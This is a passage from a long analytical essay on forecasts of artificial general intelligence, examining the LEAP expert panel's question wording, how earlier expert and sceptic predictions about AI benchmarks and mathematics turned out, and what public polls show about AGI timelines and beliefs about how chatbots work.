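The same calculation, run backwards, shows that the published figure of 23 per cent is compatible with experts who nearly rule out rapid progress and with experts who give it a one in three chance. If 90 per cent of the panel would recognise rapid progress and 20 per cent would wrongly report it, a predicted share of 23 per cent implies only a 4 per cent chance of rapid progress. If the panel is stricter, so that 60 per cent would recognise rapid progress and 5 per cent would wrongly report it, the same share implies a 33 per cent chance.

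This assumes that panellists answered the question as written, and some did not. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said that he had misread it. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not restate at the end what panellists were supposed to estimate. titotal thinks many others probably gave the chance of rapid progress or the chance of the panel's verdict instead. If so, the 23 per cent is an average of answers to different questions, and no formula can recover what the panellists believed from it.

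The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, which would leave no agreed answer for scoring a direct forecast. Votes can simply be counted. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that a panel's judgement deserves more trust than one member's. He gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's vote is uninformative, but he can still score well by predicting how his colleagues will vote. A commenter on titotal's post added that, when asked about other people, respondents can reveal opinions they would hide if asked about themselves.

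titotal answered that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Two people may both predict that half the panel will say "rapid", one because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, the other because he thinks the panel will answer at random. The institute's need for a question it can score is a good reason to ask about votes, but it is no reason to leave out the direct question. titotal would ask three things: how likely each scenario is, how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice, and, if progress is rapid, what share of the panel will say so. The last two can be scored, and the first shows what the respondent believes.

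By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report in three places, along with its own forum post. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. The error concerned one question out of 18, but that question was one of the few about AI progress in general. The original sentence, which mentioned the 23 per cent and cures for cancer, was also the kind that readers would quote without opening the report.

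The new wording doesn't address Bouchard's other objection, that even the slow scenario was ambitious and respondents could choose nothing slower. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of all this by the end of 2030 at less than one in a thousand. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, and Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, expected one in about ten years. If the slowest scenario in a questionnaire already involves a lot of progress, respondents may take it as the normal pace and adjust their answers upwards.

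Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that panellists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covers any future with less progress than it describes. He added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. Both replies are fair, but they mean that a panellist who chose "slow" might expect LLMs to stall next year or to keep improving steadily until 2030. Later results have weakened Bouchard's doubt about software. By November 2026 the best agent matched professionals on 41 per cent of the varied freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. The household robots remain the demanding part, and they depend much less on progress with LLMs.

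### What panellists expect to be missing

Wave 8 also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is close to asking about the route, but the institute's published highlights leave out the answers. LEAP's earlier questions about AI's cognitive limitations are more informative. LEAP first asked panellists to list these limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the forecasts of 277 experts, made in August and September 2025. They predicted what percentage of the expert panel would, at the end of 2030, call each item a serious limitation of the best AI systems.

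| Limitation | Median prediction | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

These are again predicted shares, so the 20 per cent for memory is not the probability experts gave to memory remaining a problem. The order of the list is more reliable than the numbers, because any confusion the wording caused should have affected every row similarly.

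The order is relevant to the dispute between Amodei and Hassabis. Panellists expected engineers to solve information storage, citing quick improvements in databases and longer-lasting contexts. They were much less hopeful about a system that can identify gaps in its knowledge and teach itself new skills. Many called this the central unsolved problem, and one wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL" (reinforcement learning). Their view is closer to that of Hassabis, who wants the model itself to change, than to that of Khoja and Hiscott, who counted long-term memory as the only item that needed a breakthrough.

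In their written reasons, panellists also disagreed explicitly about the route. Those who expected few serious limitations tended to think that more computing power, parameters and data could improve reasoning, memory and even embodiment. Those who expected many tended to see the problems as connected, and thought that solving them would take "entirely new architectures". A roboticist on the panel called robotics "severely data restricted", a shortage of training data that would also affect LeCun's world models. LEAP didn't count how many people held each view, and experts didn't generally agree on any item on the list. For embodiment, a tenth of experts predicted a share below 20 per cent and another tenth predicted one above 90 per cent.

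Experts in the same wave estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics of which one had then been solved. The median estimate was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Most of those with high forecasts thought that gradual improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially when combined with tools such as Lean. Those with low forecasts often said that the current kind of model could not do it, and several named neuro-symbolic systems as the alternative. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the proof that Claude helped to find used an LLM and Lean. This supports the first group's view, at least in mathematics, though Lean is itself symbolic AI.

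### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

LEAP has a way of measuring how much of the spread in its forecasts comes from people disagreeing. For many questions a panellist gives three numbers, a middle estimate and the two values between which the answer has an even chance of falling. The institute fits a probability distribution to the three and then pools everybody's distributions into one. The variance of the pooled distribution (the average squared distance from its mean) splits exactly into two parts:

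total variance = (1/*n*) Σ *σᵢ*² + (1/*n*) Σ (*μᵢ* − *M*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasters, *μᵢ* is the mean of forecaster *i*'s distribution, *σᵢ* is its standard deviation and *M* is the average of the means. The first part is the average of the forecasters' own variances, which measures how unsure they are individually. The second part measures how far apart their means are.

Suppose one forecaster centres her forecast of AGI on 2035 and another centres hers on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance of their forecasts is 10², or 100. Each centre is 10 years from their mean of 2045, so the variance due to disagreement is also 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from the forecasters' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. If each standard deviation were one year, the total would be 101, and disagreement would account for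 about 99 per cent of it.

Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the variance across LEAP's forecasts. For the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2040, for example, 54 per cent of the variance came from individual uncertainty and 46 per cent from disagreement. So the panel isn't split into two confident camps. Wave 8 suggests that experts are also individually uncertain about when AGI will arrive. Even assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median expert's range for the middle half of the possibilities spanned 26 years, from 2039 to 2065.

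But individual uncertainty can hide a dispute about the route. The forecaster who says 2035 might believe LLMs are enough, while the one who says 2055 might believe AGI needs a new method. Two other people might each give even odds to these two views, expecting AGI around 2035 if the first is true and around 2055 if the second is. Each of their distributions would have a mean of 2045 and a variance of 200. Their pooled curve would be identical to the earlier one, but the formula would attribute all of the variance to individual uncertainty and none to disagreement.

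The pooled dates would therefore look the same whether panellists were deeply divided about LLMs or had no firm opinion about them. The split helps to tell these cases apart, but it can't show that people are unsure about LLMs in particular, since doubts about chip supplies or regulation would widen their forecasts in the same way. LEAP could find out by asking each panellist how likely it is that LLMs with a few additions will be enough for AGI, and what date they would forecast if they are and if they aren't.

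## How earlier predictions by experts turned out

Forecasts of AGI by 2050 can't be checked yet, but many of experts' shorter-range predictions can. Broad panels mostly expected progress in mathematics, language and software to take longer than it did. The boldest forecasts, in 1965 and again in 2025, gave dates that were too early. These results help in judging the dates experts give, but much less in judging whether LLMs will lead to AGI.

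### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They forecast the answers to 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. Four of these concerned AI's performance in mathematics and language, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

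| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. On the Olympiad alone, the specialists' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes shows that the specialists' forecasts would fit the results about 65 times as well if the outcomes were independent. But all four resulted from better LLMs, so anyone who underestimated LLMs was likely to underestimate all four outcomes. It is safer to count them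 as little more than one surprise.

Even that lead may not reflect better knowledge of AI, because people who expect fast progress in their own field will seem knowledgeable whenever it moves fast. Specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there their optimism made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists predicted that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual total was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

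Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. Even so, the existing trend is probably a better starting point than an expert's forecast for predicting next year's benchmark scores.

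Forecasts made a year ahead have been better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals, predicted that year's results in a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, they predicted 88 per cent and the result was 80.9. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity tasks (62 per cent predicted, 82 actual) and much too low for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion predicted, $30.4 billion actual). The group underestimated revenue even though half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030.

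### A Millennium Prize Problem

The median expert in LEAP's second wave gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared about fourteen months after the survey. If the 10 per cent is spread evenly over the time from the survey to the end of 2027, the forecast implies about a 5 per cent chance of success within those fourteen months.

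The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50 per cent chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. For 2040, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 30 to 81 per cent, the top tenth were 95 per cent or more, and the bottom tenth were 10 per cent or less.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events with a forecast probability of 10 per cent happen about one time in ten. One event can't show whether the panel is well calibrated. If the panel is either well calibrated or so cautious that its "10 per cent" events happen 30 per cent of the time, the proof is three times as likely in the second case. Someone who started at even odds between the two should now be 75 per cent sure that the panel is too cautious. The forecasts for the three dates count as only one test, because the same proof settles all of them. People are also checking this forecast because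 something spectacular happened, while the panel's forecasts about things that still haven't happened attract no attention. A fairer sample will come from the less dramatic predictions for 2027 in the same wave, such as AI using 4 per cent of American electricity and AI-discovered drugs making up 1.6 per cent of sales of recently approved drugs.

The panellists' written reasons are more informative than the score. Many with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That was the rate for human mathematicians, so it was a poor guide once AI could do much of the work. Others cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, and concluded that the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible to meet whatever AI could do. This second group was forecasting when the prize would be awarded, so the proof doesn't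 contradict them.

Some of the optimists had weak reasons too, although they were right about the outcome. They relied on a statement by Hassabis in January 2025 that DeepMind, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might have a solution within eighteen months. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, not the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude is another company's model, so the statement had little to do with the outcome.

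LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath was also too low. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75 per cent on the test's three easier tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on the fourth and hardest tier, where models had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems when the panel answered. A system that good on the hardest problems would almost certainly pass 75 per cent on the easier tiers. This miss is weaker evidence than an independent one would be, because the same advances in mathematical reasoning probably explain both results.

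### How long a task models can finish

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. In a LEAP survey, the median expert expected the 80 per cent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The record rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes in May, while the survey was still open.

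METR has since added much longer tasks, in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is not comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours, because METR's headline horizons usually refer to 50 per cent success and the panel was predicting the 80 per cent horizon. Applying the doubling time to May's figure gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 11 hours by the end of November. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from Epoch AI's index of benchmarks and gets 26.7 hours for September 1.

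Both numbers are estimates. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the older set of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take hardly changes the doubling time, but that a systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing 11 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost five hours, so the panel's forecast was very probably too low, though by an uncertain amount.

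Good forecasters working alone had trouble with the same question. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. A model released in February reached an estimated 12 hours. In March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If the November figure means 40 hours at 50 per cent success, the horizon would be a little over 50 hours at the end of December, which is higher than she forecast in January but lower than she forecast in March.

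The size of such errors is also hard to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks is much harder for AI than going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A threefold forecasting error therefore represents more progress when tasks take several hours than when they take a few minutes.

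The panel underestimated what models can do on METR's tests, but forecasters who expected slow progress may have been closer to the truth about how useful models are in everyday work. According to Faisal, Naam used data from inside the companies to estimate that models could complete real tasks of up to 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 per cent reliability. METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. When METR asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use, the best result was "borderline above the bar", and the staff used none of the tests.

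### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They could not do so in 1985, or for decades afterwards.

At a 2018 conference in Prague on human-level AI, 37 per cent of the people polled expected it within ten years, 28 per cent expected it to take twenty, and only 2 per cent said never, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*. The optimism is unsurprising, because the poll's organisers, GoodAI and SingularityNET, were both trying to build such systems and the audience had come to hear about them. The ten years end in 2028, so it is too soon to call the 37 per cent wrong. At the same conference, Ben Goertzel, who runs SingularityNET, jokingly set the date at December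 8, 2026, his sixtieth birthday.

Some predictions by company leaders did not come true on time. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. That did not happen, unless "smarter" refers only to certain subjects. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He later said that the 90 per cent prediction had come true for many teams at Anthropic, a narrower claim than most listeners had understood him to make. Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has only just begun.

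Some independent forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August. The best model had reached about 75 per cent, as a commenter noted on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). That month ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was faster than the historical average but slower than the boldest forecasts, and it did not overtake most of the cautious ones until 2026.

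### What LLMs would never do

Sceptics' claims should also be checked against what happened. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on any of the problems. An expert on the LEAP panel cited this as a reason for a low forecast, but the claim was out of date seventeen months later. Panellists who thought that current models could not do such mathematics can point out that Claude had Lean and a human guide, but the forecasting question counted substantial help from AI as well as a complete solution.

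In January 2022, LeCun made a more specific prediction when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. His reason was that no text explains this because everyone knows it. OpenAI's text models could answer such questions within about a year, which contradicted his prediction. LeCun can reply that answering in words doesn't require a working knowledge of physics, and today's video generators do still get physics wrong.

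Many sceptical claims can't be marked right or wrong. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but he gave no date or measurement that would count as getting past it. A claim that LLMs will never do something can be disproved at any time, though no deadline can confirm it. The optimistic claim that LLMs will get there eventually could be confirmed one day but can't be disproved. It is therefore easy to find failed predictions by sceptics, and easy for optimists to avoid making any, so counting each side's mistakes is a poor way to judge which side understands the subject better.

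In December 2024 Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check and writing books of Pulitzer quality. The bet has judges, but it covers any kind of AI. If a neuro-symbolic system did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose even though he had been right about the route.

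### From milestones to the route

Since the beginning of AI, people have confused when a machine will achieve something with how it will achieve it. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They expected programs to succeed by using the kinds of shortcuts that people use. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline, by examining some 200 million positions a second.

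The Olympiad question had a similar problem, because it covered only the result and not the method. Forecasters answered it in 2022, when the leading language models were mainly text predictors. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. A year later, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold while writing in ordinary language. Someone who had predicted that a Lean-based system would reach gold in 2025 would have scored very well in the tournament despite being wrong about the method.

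Someone who gave the Olympiad gold a 2 per cent chance because LLMs "can't reason" should now have less confidence in that reason. The result barely affects LeCun's view, because he thinks language models are suited to mathematics and doubts them on other grounds. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks, so we can't decide whom to believe about the more distant future just by looking at who forecast benchmarks best.

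Results since 2022 can't confirm or refute "scaling alone", because no company has relied only on scaling. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt observed that much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far larger than GPT-4's had not brought a very large jump. OpenAI's pre-training did improve suddenly in 2026, but in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes this to two years of research reaching the models at about the same time as larger training runs. If so, believers in either scale or new methods could have predicted the jump correctly.

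The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, linked the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. By November 2026 growth had not slowed, since time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If growth doesn't slow in 2027 either, the explanation will look doubtful.

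A scorable prediction about how AGI will be reached would separate the milestone from the method. For example, forecasters could first estimate the chance that some system will match professionals on 90 per cent of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* by the end of 2030. They would then estimate the chance that, if one does, an LLM whose parameters stay fixed during each project does most of the system's planning. A panel chosen in advance, with access to the system's design, would judge whether the LLM had done so. If no system reached 90 per cent, the second forecast would not be scored.

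Suppose, using invented numbers, that Amodei gave the second part an 80 per cent chance, Hassabis 40 and LeCun 10. Their squared errors would be 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81 if the answer were yes, and 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01 if it were no. Lower is better, so each man would have something to lose, and none could gain by being right only about the date. LeCun might reasonably ask for a second milestone in the physical world, such as a day's housework in an unfamiliar home. LEAP's question about which limitations its experts will still consider serious in 2030 already covers part of this, because it includes continual learning, but it doesn't cover what kind of system will have overcome them.

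Researchers could test the claim about scale alone within months. A laboratory would train a model with ten times the computing power of an earlier one, using the same training method and data sources, and outsiders would publish predictions of its scores beforehand. Companies have little reason to do this at full size, since they would have to spend heavily on a model that lacked their latest improvements.

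## What the public thinks

Pollsters regularly ask people whether AI worries them, whether it is moving too fast, whether they trust it and how often they use it. They seldom ask when AGI will arrive, and they don't seem to have asked in any large poll whether LLMs will lead to it. Anyone who says what the public believes about that is inferring it from answers to other questions.

Polls that name LLMs mostly ask about their use. In early 2025, Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) asked Americans, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) large language models", and gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples. Half said yes. But polls about machine intelligence often don't mention LLMs. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) quotes a question that YouGov asks twice a year. Respondents choose whether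 robots "will be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans", will never do so, or mostly have already. Respondents may differ in whether they take "robots" to include chatbots like ChatGPT or only physical machines.

Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, an article from the first wave of interest in ChatGPT, comes closest to addressing whether the public sees large language models as a path to AGI. "Singularity" usually means a point after which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. But someone who believes AI tools can reach that point might expect it to happen either because the tools grow larger or because somebody invents a new method.

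### Dates for AGI

Answers to the few polls that ask about timing range from "in two years" to "never". GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which 2,000 Americans estimated the chance that, by certain years, machines would beat the typical person at almost all economically important tasks. In 2023, the polling firm Public First asked both Americans and Britons about human-level AGI. For *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked 1,099 Americans about timing between May and July 2023, using the wording "If you had to guess, how many years from now". For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden in 2024 whether AI would ever produce machines that could match people at "all types of jobs", and received 1,026 responses.

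| Poll | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | Better than the typical person at almost all economically important tasks | Median chance of 54% by 2028 |
| Public First, US, 2023 | Human-level AGI | Between 2023 and 2029, on average |
| Public First, UK, 2023 | Human-level AGI | Between 2030 and 2039, on average |
| Anthis and colleagues, US, 2023 | "Artificial general intelligence" | Median of two years |
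| Anthis and colleagues, US, 2023 | "Human-level AI" | Median of five years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | All types of jobs as well as humans | 72% never; 13% within ten years |

The surveys differ in country and year, but their wording probably matters at least as much. Anthis and colleagues gave respondents no definition of AGI or human-level AI, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although most researchers use the terms for nearly the same thing. They also expected superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI. They may have thought "general" sounded more modest than "human-level". The medians exclude everyone who answered "never", which makes them earlier.

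The Swedish question sets a much higher bar, since "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and surgery. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that it resembles AI Impacts' question about occupations, for which researchers gave a date 69 years later than for the question about tasks. Oddly, more Swedish respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34 per cent) than expected machines that could do every job (28 per cent). Many respondents probably judged each scenario separately and had heard more about the first, though the answers could be consistent, since a program without a body might outwit everyone and still be unable to lay bricks.

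### How capable people expect AI to become

LEAP has the best comparison between the public and experts because all its panellists answer the same carefully defined questions. However, its public sample is unusual. Murphy and colleagues recruited about 1,400 people, mostly from those who had taken part in earlier demanding projects lasting several weeks. They then invited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't correct for differences in interest in forecasting. The median public participant spent 29 minutes on each survey, which few people would do for an ordinary poll.

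Murphy and colleagues checked whether carelessness explained the public's answers by comparing respondents who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute published these results from Wave 8 of LEAP:

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040, average level on a scale up to 10 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
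| Year when AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, median | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

The public's average on the impact scale is much closer to level 7 (credit cards) than to level 8 (electricity). It had risen by only 0.07 in nine months, much less than the experts' average had.

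The public's date for eight-hour tasks is much later than their own figures imply. A straight line from the April record of 1.5 hours through the 3 hours they expected by the end of 2026 reaches eight hours in 2029, eight years before their date. The same calculation for the experts gives 2028, two years before theirs. Only the superforecasters' date matches a straight line, and METR's measure had been growing exponentially. If it has kept doubling every 3.6 months, models passed eight hours in about October 2026. Some panellists may have allowed for METR abandoning the test, but that is unlikely to explain an eight-year gap.

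YouGov (2026) found something similar in a poll of a more ordinary sample, 1,099 US adult citizens. In the poll, which ended on April 2, respondents compared AI with professionals on a random 15 of 22 abilities, first as it is now and then as they expected it to be in ten years. On average, 19 per cent said AI was better than professionals now, and 23 per cent said it would be better in ten years. The share rose most for diagnosing illness, from 22 to 31 per cent. For creating software, it rose from 34 to 37 per cent.

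Taken literally, these answers mean that people expect almost no progress in the next decade, though they may not have meant that. The share who thought AI better than professional translators was 47 per cent for now and 45 per cent for ten years' time. The difference is within sampling error, but hardly anybody can expect translation software not to improve in ten years. Some respondents probably repeated the answer they had just given, and some may have chosen "much worse than people" to express dislike of the idea. For complex ethical decisions, 36 per cent chose that answer both for now and for ten years' time.

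Survey answers about AI's intelligence can also reflect feelings about the people it is compared with. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that in July 2026, 33 per cent thought AI could think better than the average person and 29 per cent thought it was worse. Respondents favoured AI most on questions of fact, where 44 per cent preferred it and 18 per cent preferred people, and least on creativity, where 25 per cent preferred it and 37 per cent preferred people. When the comparison was with a political party, Democrats were much more likely to say AI was smarter than Republicans than to say it was smarter than Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse.

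### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data. Most people knew the basic purpose, with 86 per cent saying that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer knew how. Asked what happens when someone types a question, they chose as follows:

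- 45 per cent said the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28 per cent said it guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned.
- 21 per cent said it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6 per cent said a person in the background writes the answer.

Someone guessing at random among the four options would have chosen word prediction 25 per cent of the time. Regular users did no better than everyone else, at 27 per cent. Asked how AI learns to write, 39 per cent correctly said that it had read huge amounts of text, and 33 per cent said that programmers had written down rules.

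Mishra counts the database answer as wrong, and it is wrong about the model itself. The mistake was more reasonable in 2025 than it would have been in 2022, because many chatbots could by then search the web, and someone who had seen ChatGPT list its sources had some reason to think it was looking things up.

Each of these pictures leads to a different view of the route to AGI. If a chatbot retrieves stored answers, a bigger one just stores more of them, and it could never prove something that nobody had proved. A person who believes this should say that LLMs won't lead to AGI, but not for any reason that LeCun or Chollet would give. They should also be astonished that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If programmers write the rules, progress depends on how many rules people can think of. That is a fair description of symbolic AI, which Marcus says LLMs lack.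 Only someone who knows that the model learns to predict text can ask whether getting better at prediction eventually requires general intelligence. Knowing this doesn't settle the question, since Amodei and LeCun agree about how LLMs work but disagree about whether they lead to AGI.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls such pictures "folk theories", informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to treat it. Researchers have them too, since the term describes the kind of explanation, not who holds it. Folk theories can also change with how a technology is presented, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports. In contrast to the companion framing, a video script from that study explains that LLMs "simply predict what word comes next".

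Many people attribute some kind of mind to LLMs. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, Americans rated LLMs on a scale from 0 to 100, giving them an average of 58 for thinking analytically, 41 for self-awareness and 33 for experiencing emotions. The survey defined LLMs as algorithms that recognise, summarise and generate text, and respondents rated them lower than AI in general. The average of 41 for self-awareness could mean that most people were unsure, or that some were confident LLMs are self-aware and others ruled it out.

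### Speed, benefit and understanding

The public and the experts can disagree about how fast AI will advance, what benefits it will bring, or how to understand the technology. They can disagree about one of these without disagreeing about the others.

Whether the public expects faster or slower AI progress than experts depends on the question. Members of the public surveyed by LEAP expect slower progress than experts on most measures. But Americans surveyed in 2023 expected AGI in two years, while AI Impacts' researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. LEAP describes a milestone in detail and provides past figures, whereas the survey of Americans asked for a number without defining the term. LEAP's answers deserve more weight because its respondents knew what they were forecasting, though the answers are less informative about people who would never join such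 a panel.

The gap in expected benefit is more consistent. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of US adults. LEAP's experts gave almost the same figure as Pew's, but its public respondents were 25 points more positive than Pew's. This suggests LEAP's engaged volunteers like AI more than the wider public does, although different answer options could explain some of the difference. In YouGov's April poll, 31 per cent expected positive effects on society, which is between the Pew and LEAP figures for the public.

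People can expect AI to be very capable and still expect little good from it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, 19 per cent on the economy and 17 per cent on mental health. In Sweden, 83 per cent expected major medical advances, but only 40 per cent expected a major improvement in living standards. The experts LEAP surveys expect faster progress than the members of the public it surveys, but the two groups are almost equally pessimistic about AI's effect on relationships.

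Better understanding doesn't reliably change the forecast either. In GovAI's survey, respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 50 per cent by 2028, and everyone else gave 54 per cent. Results may also depend on whether pollsters test knowledge or just ask about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who scored well on a knowledge test wanted stricter regulation of advanced AI than those who scored badly. People who said they were experts or used AI often held views closer to those of the low scorers. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so someone else should replicate its finding that informed people agree with it.

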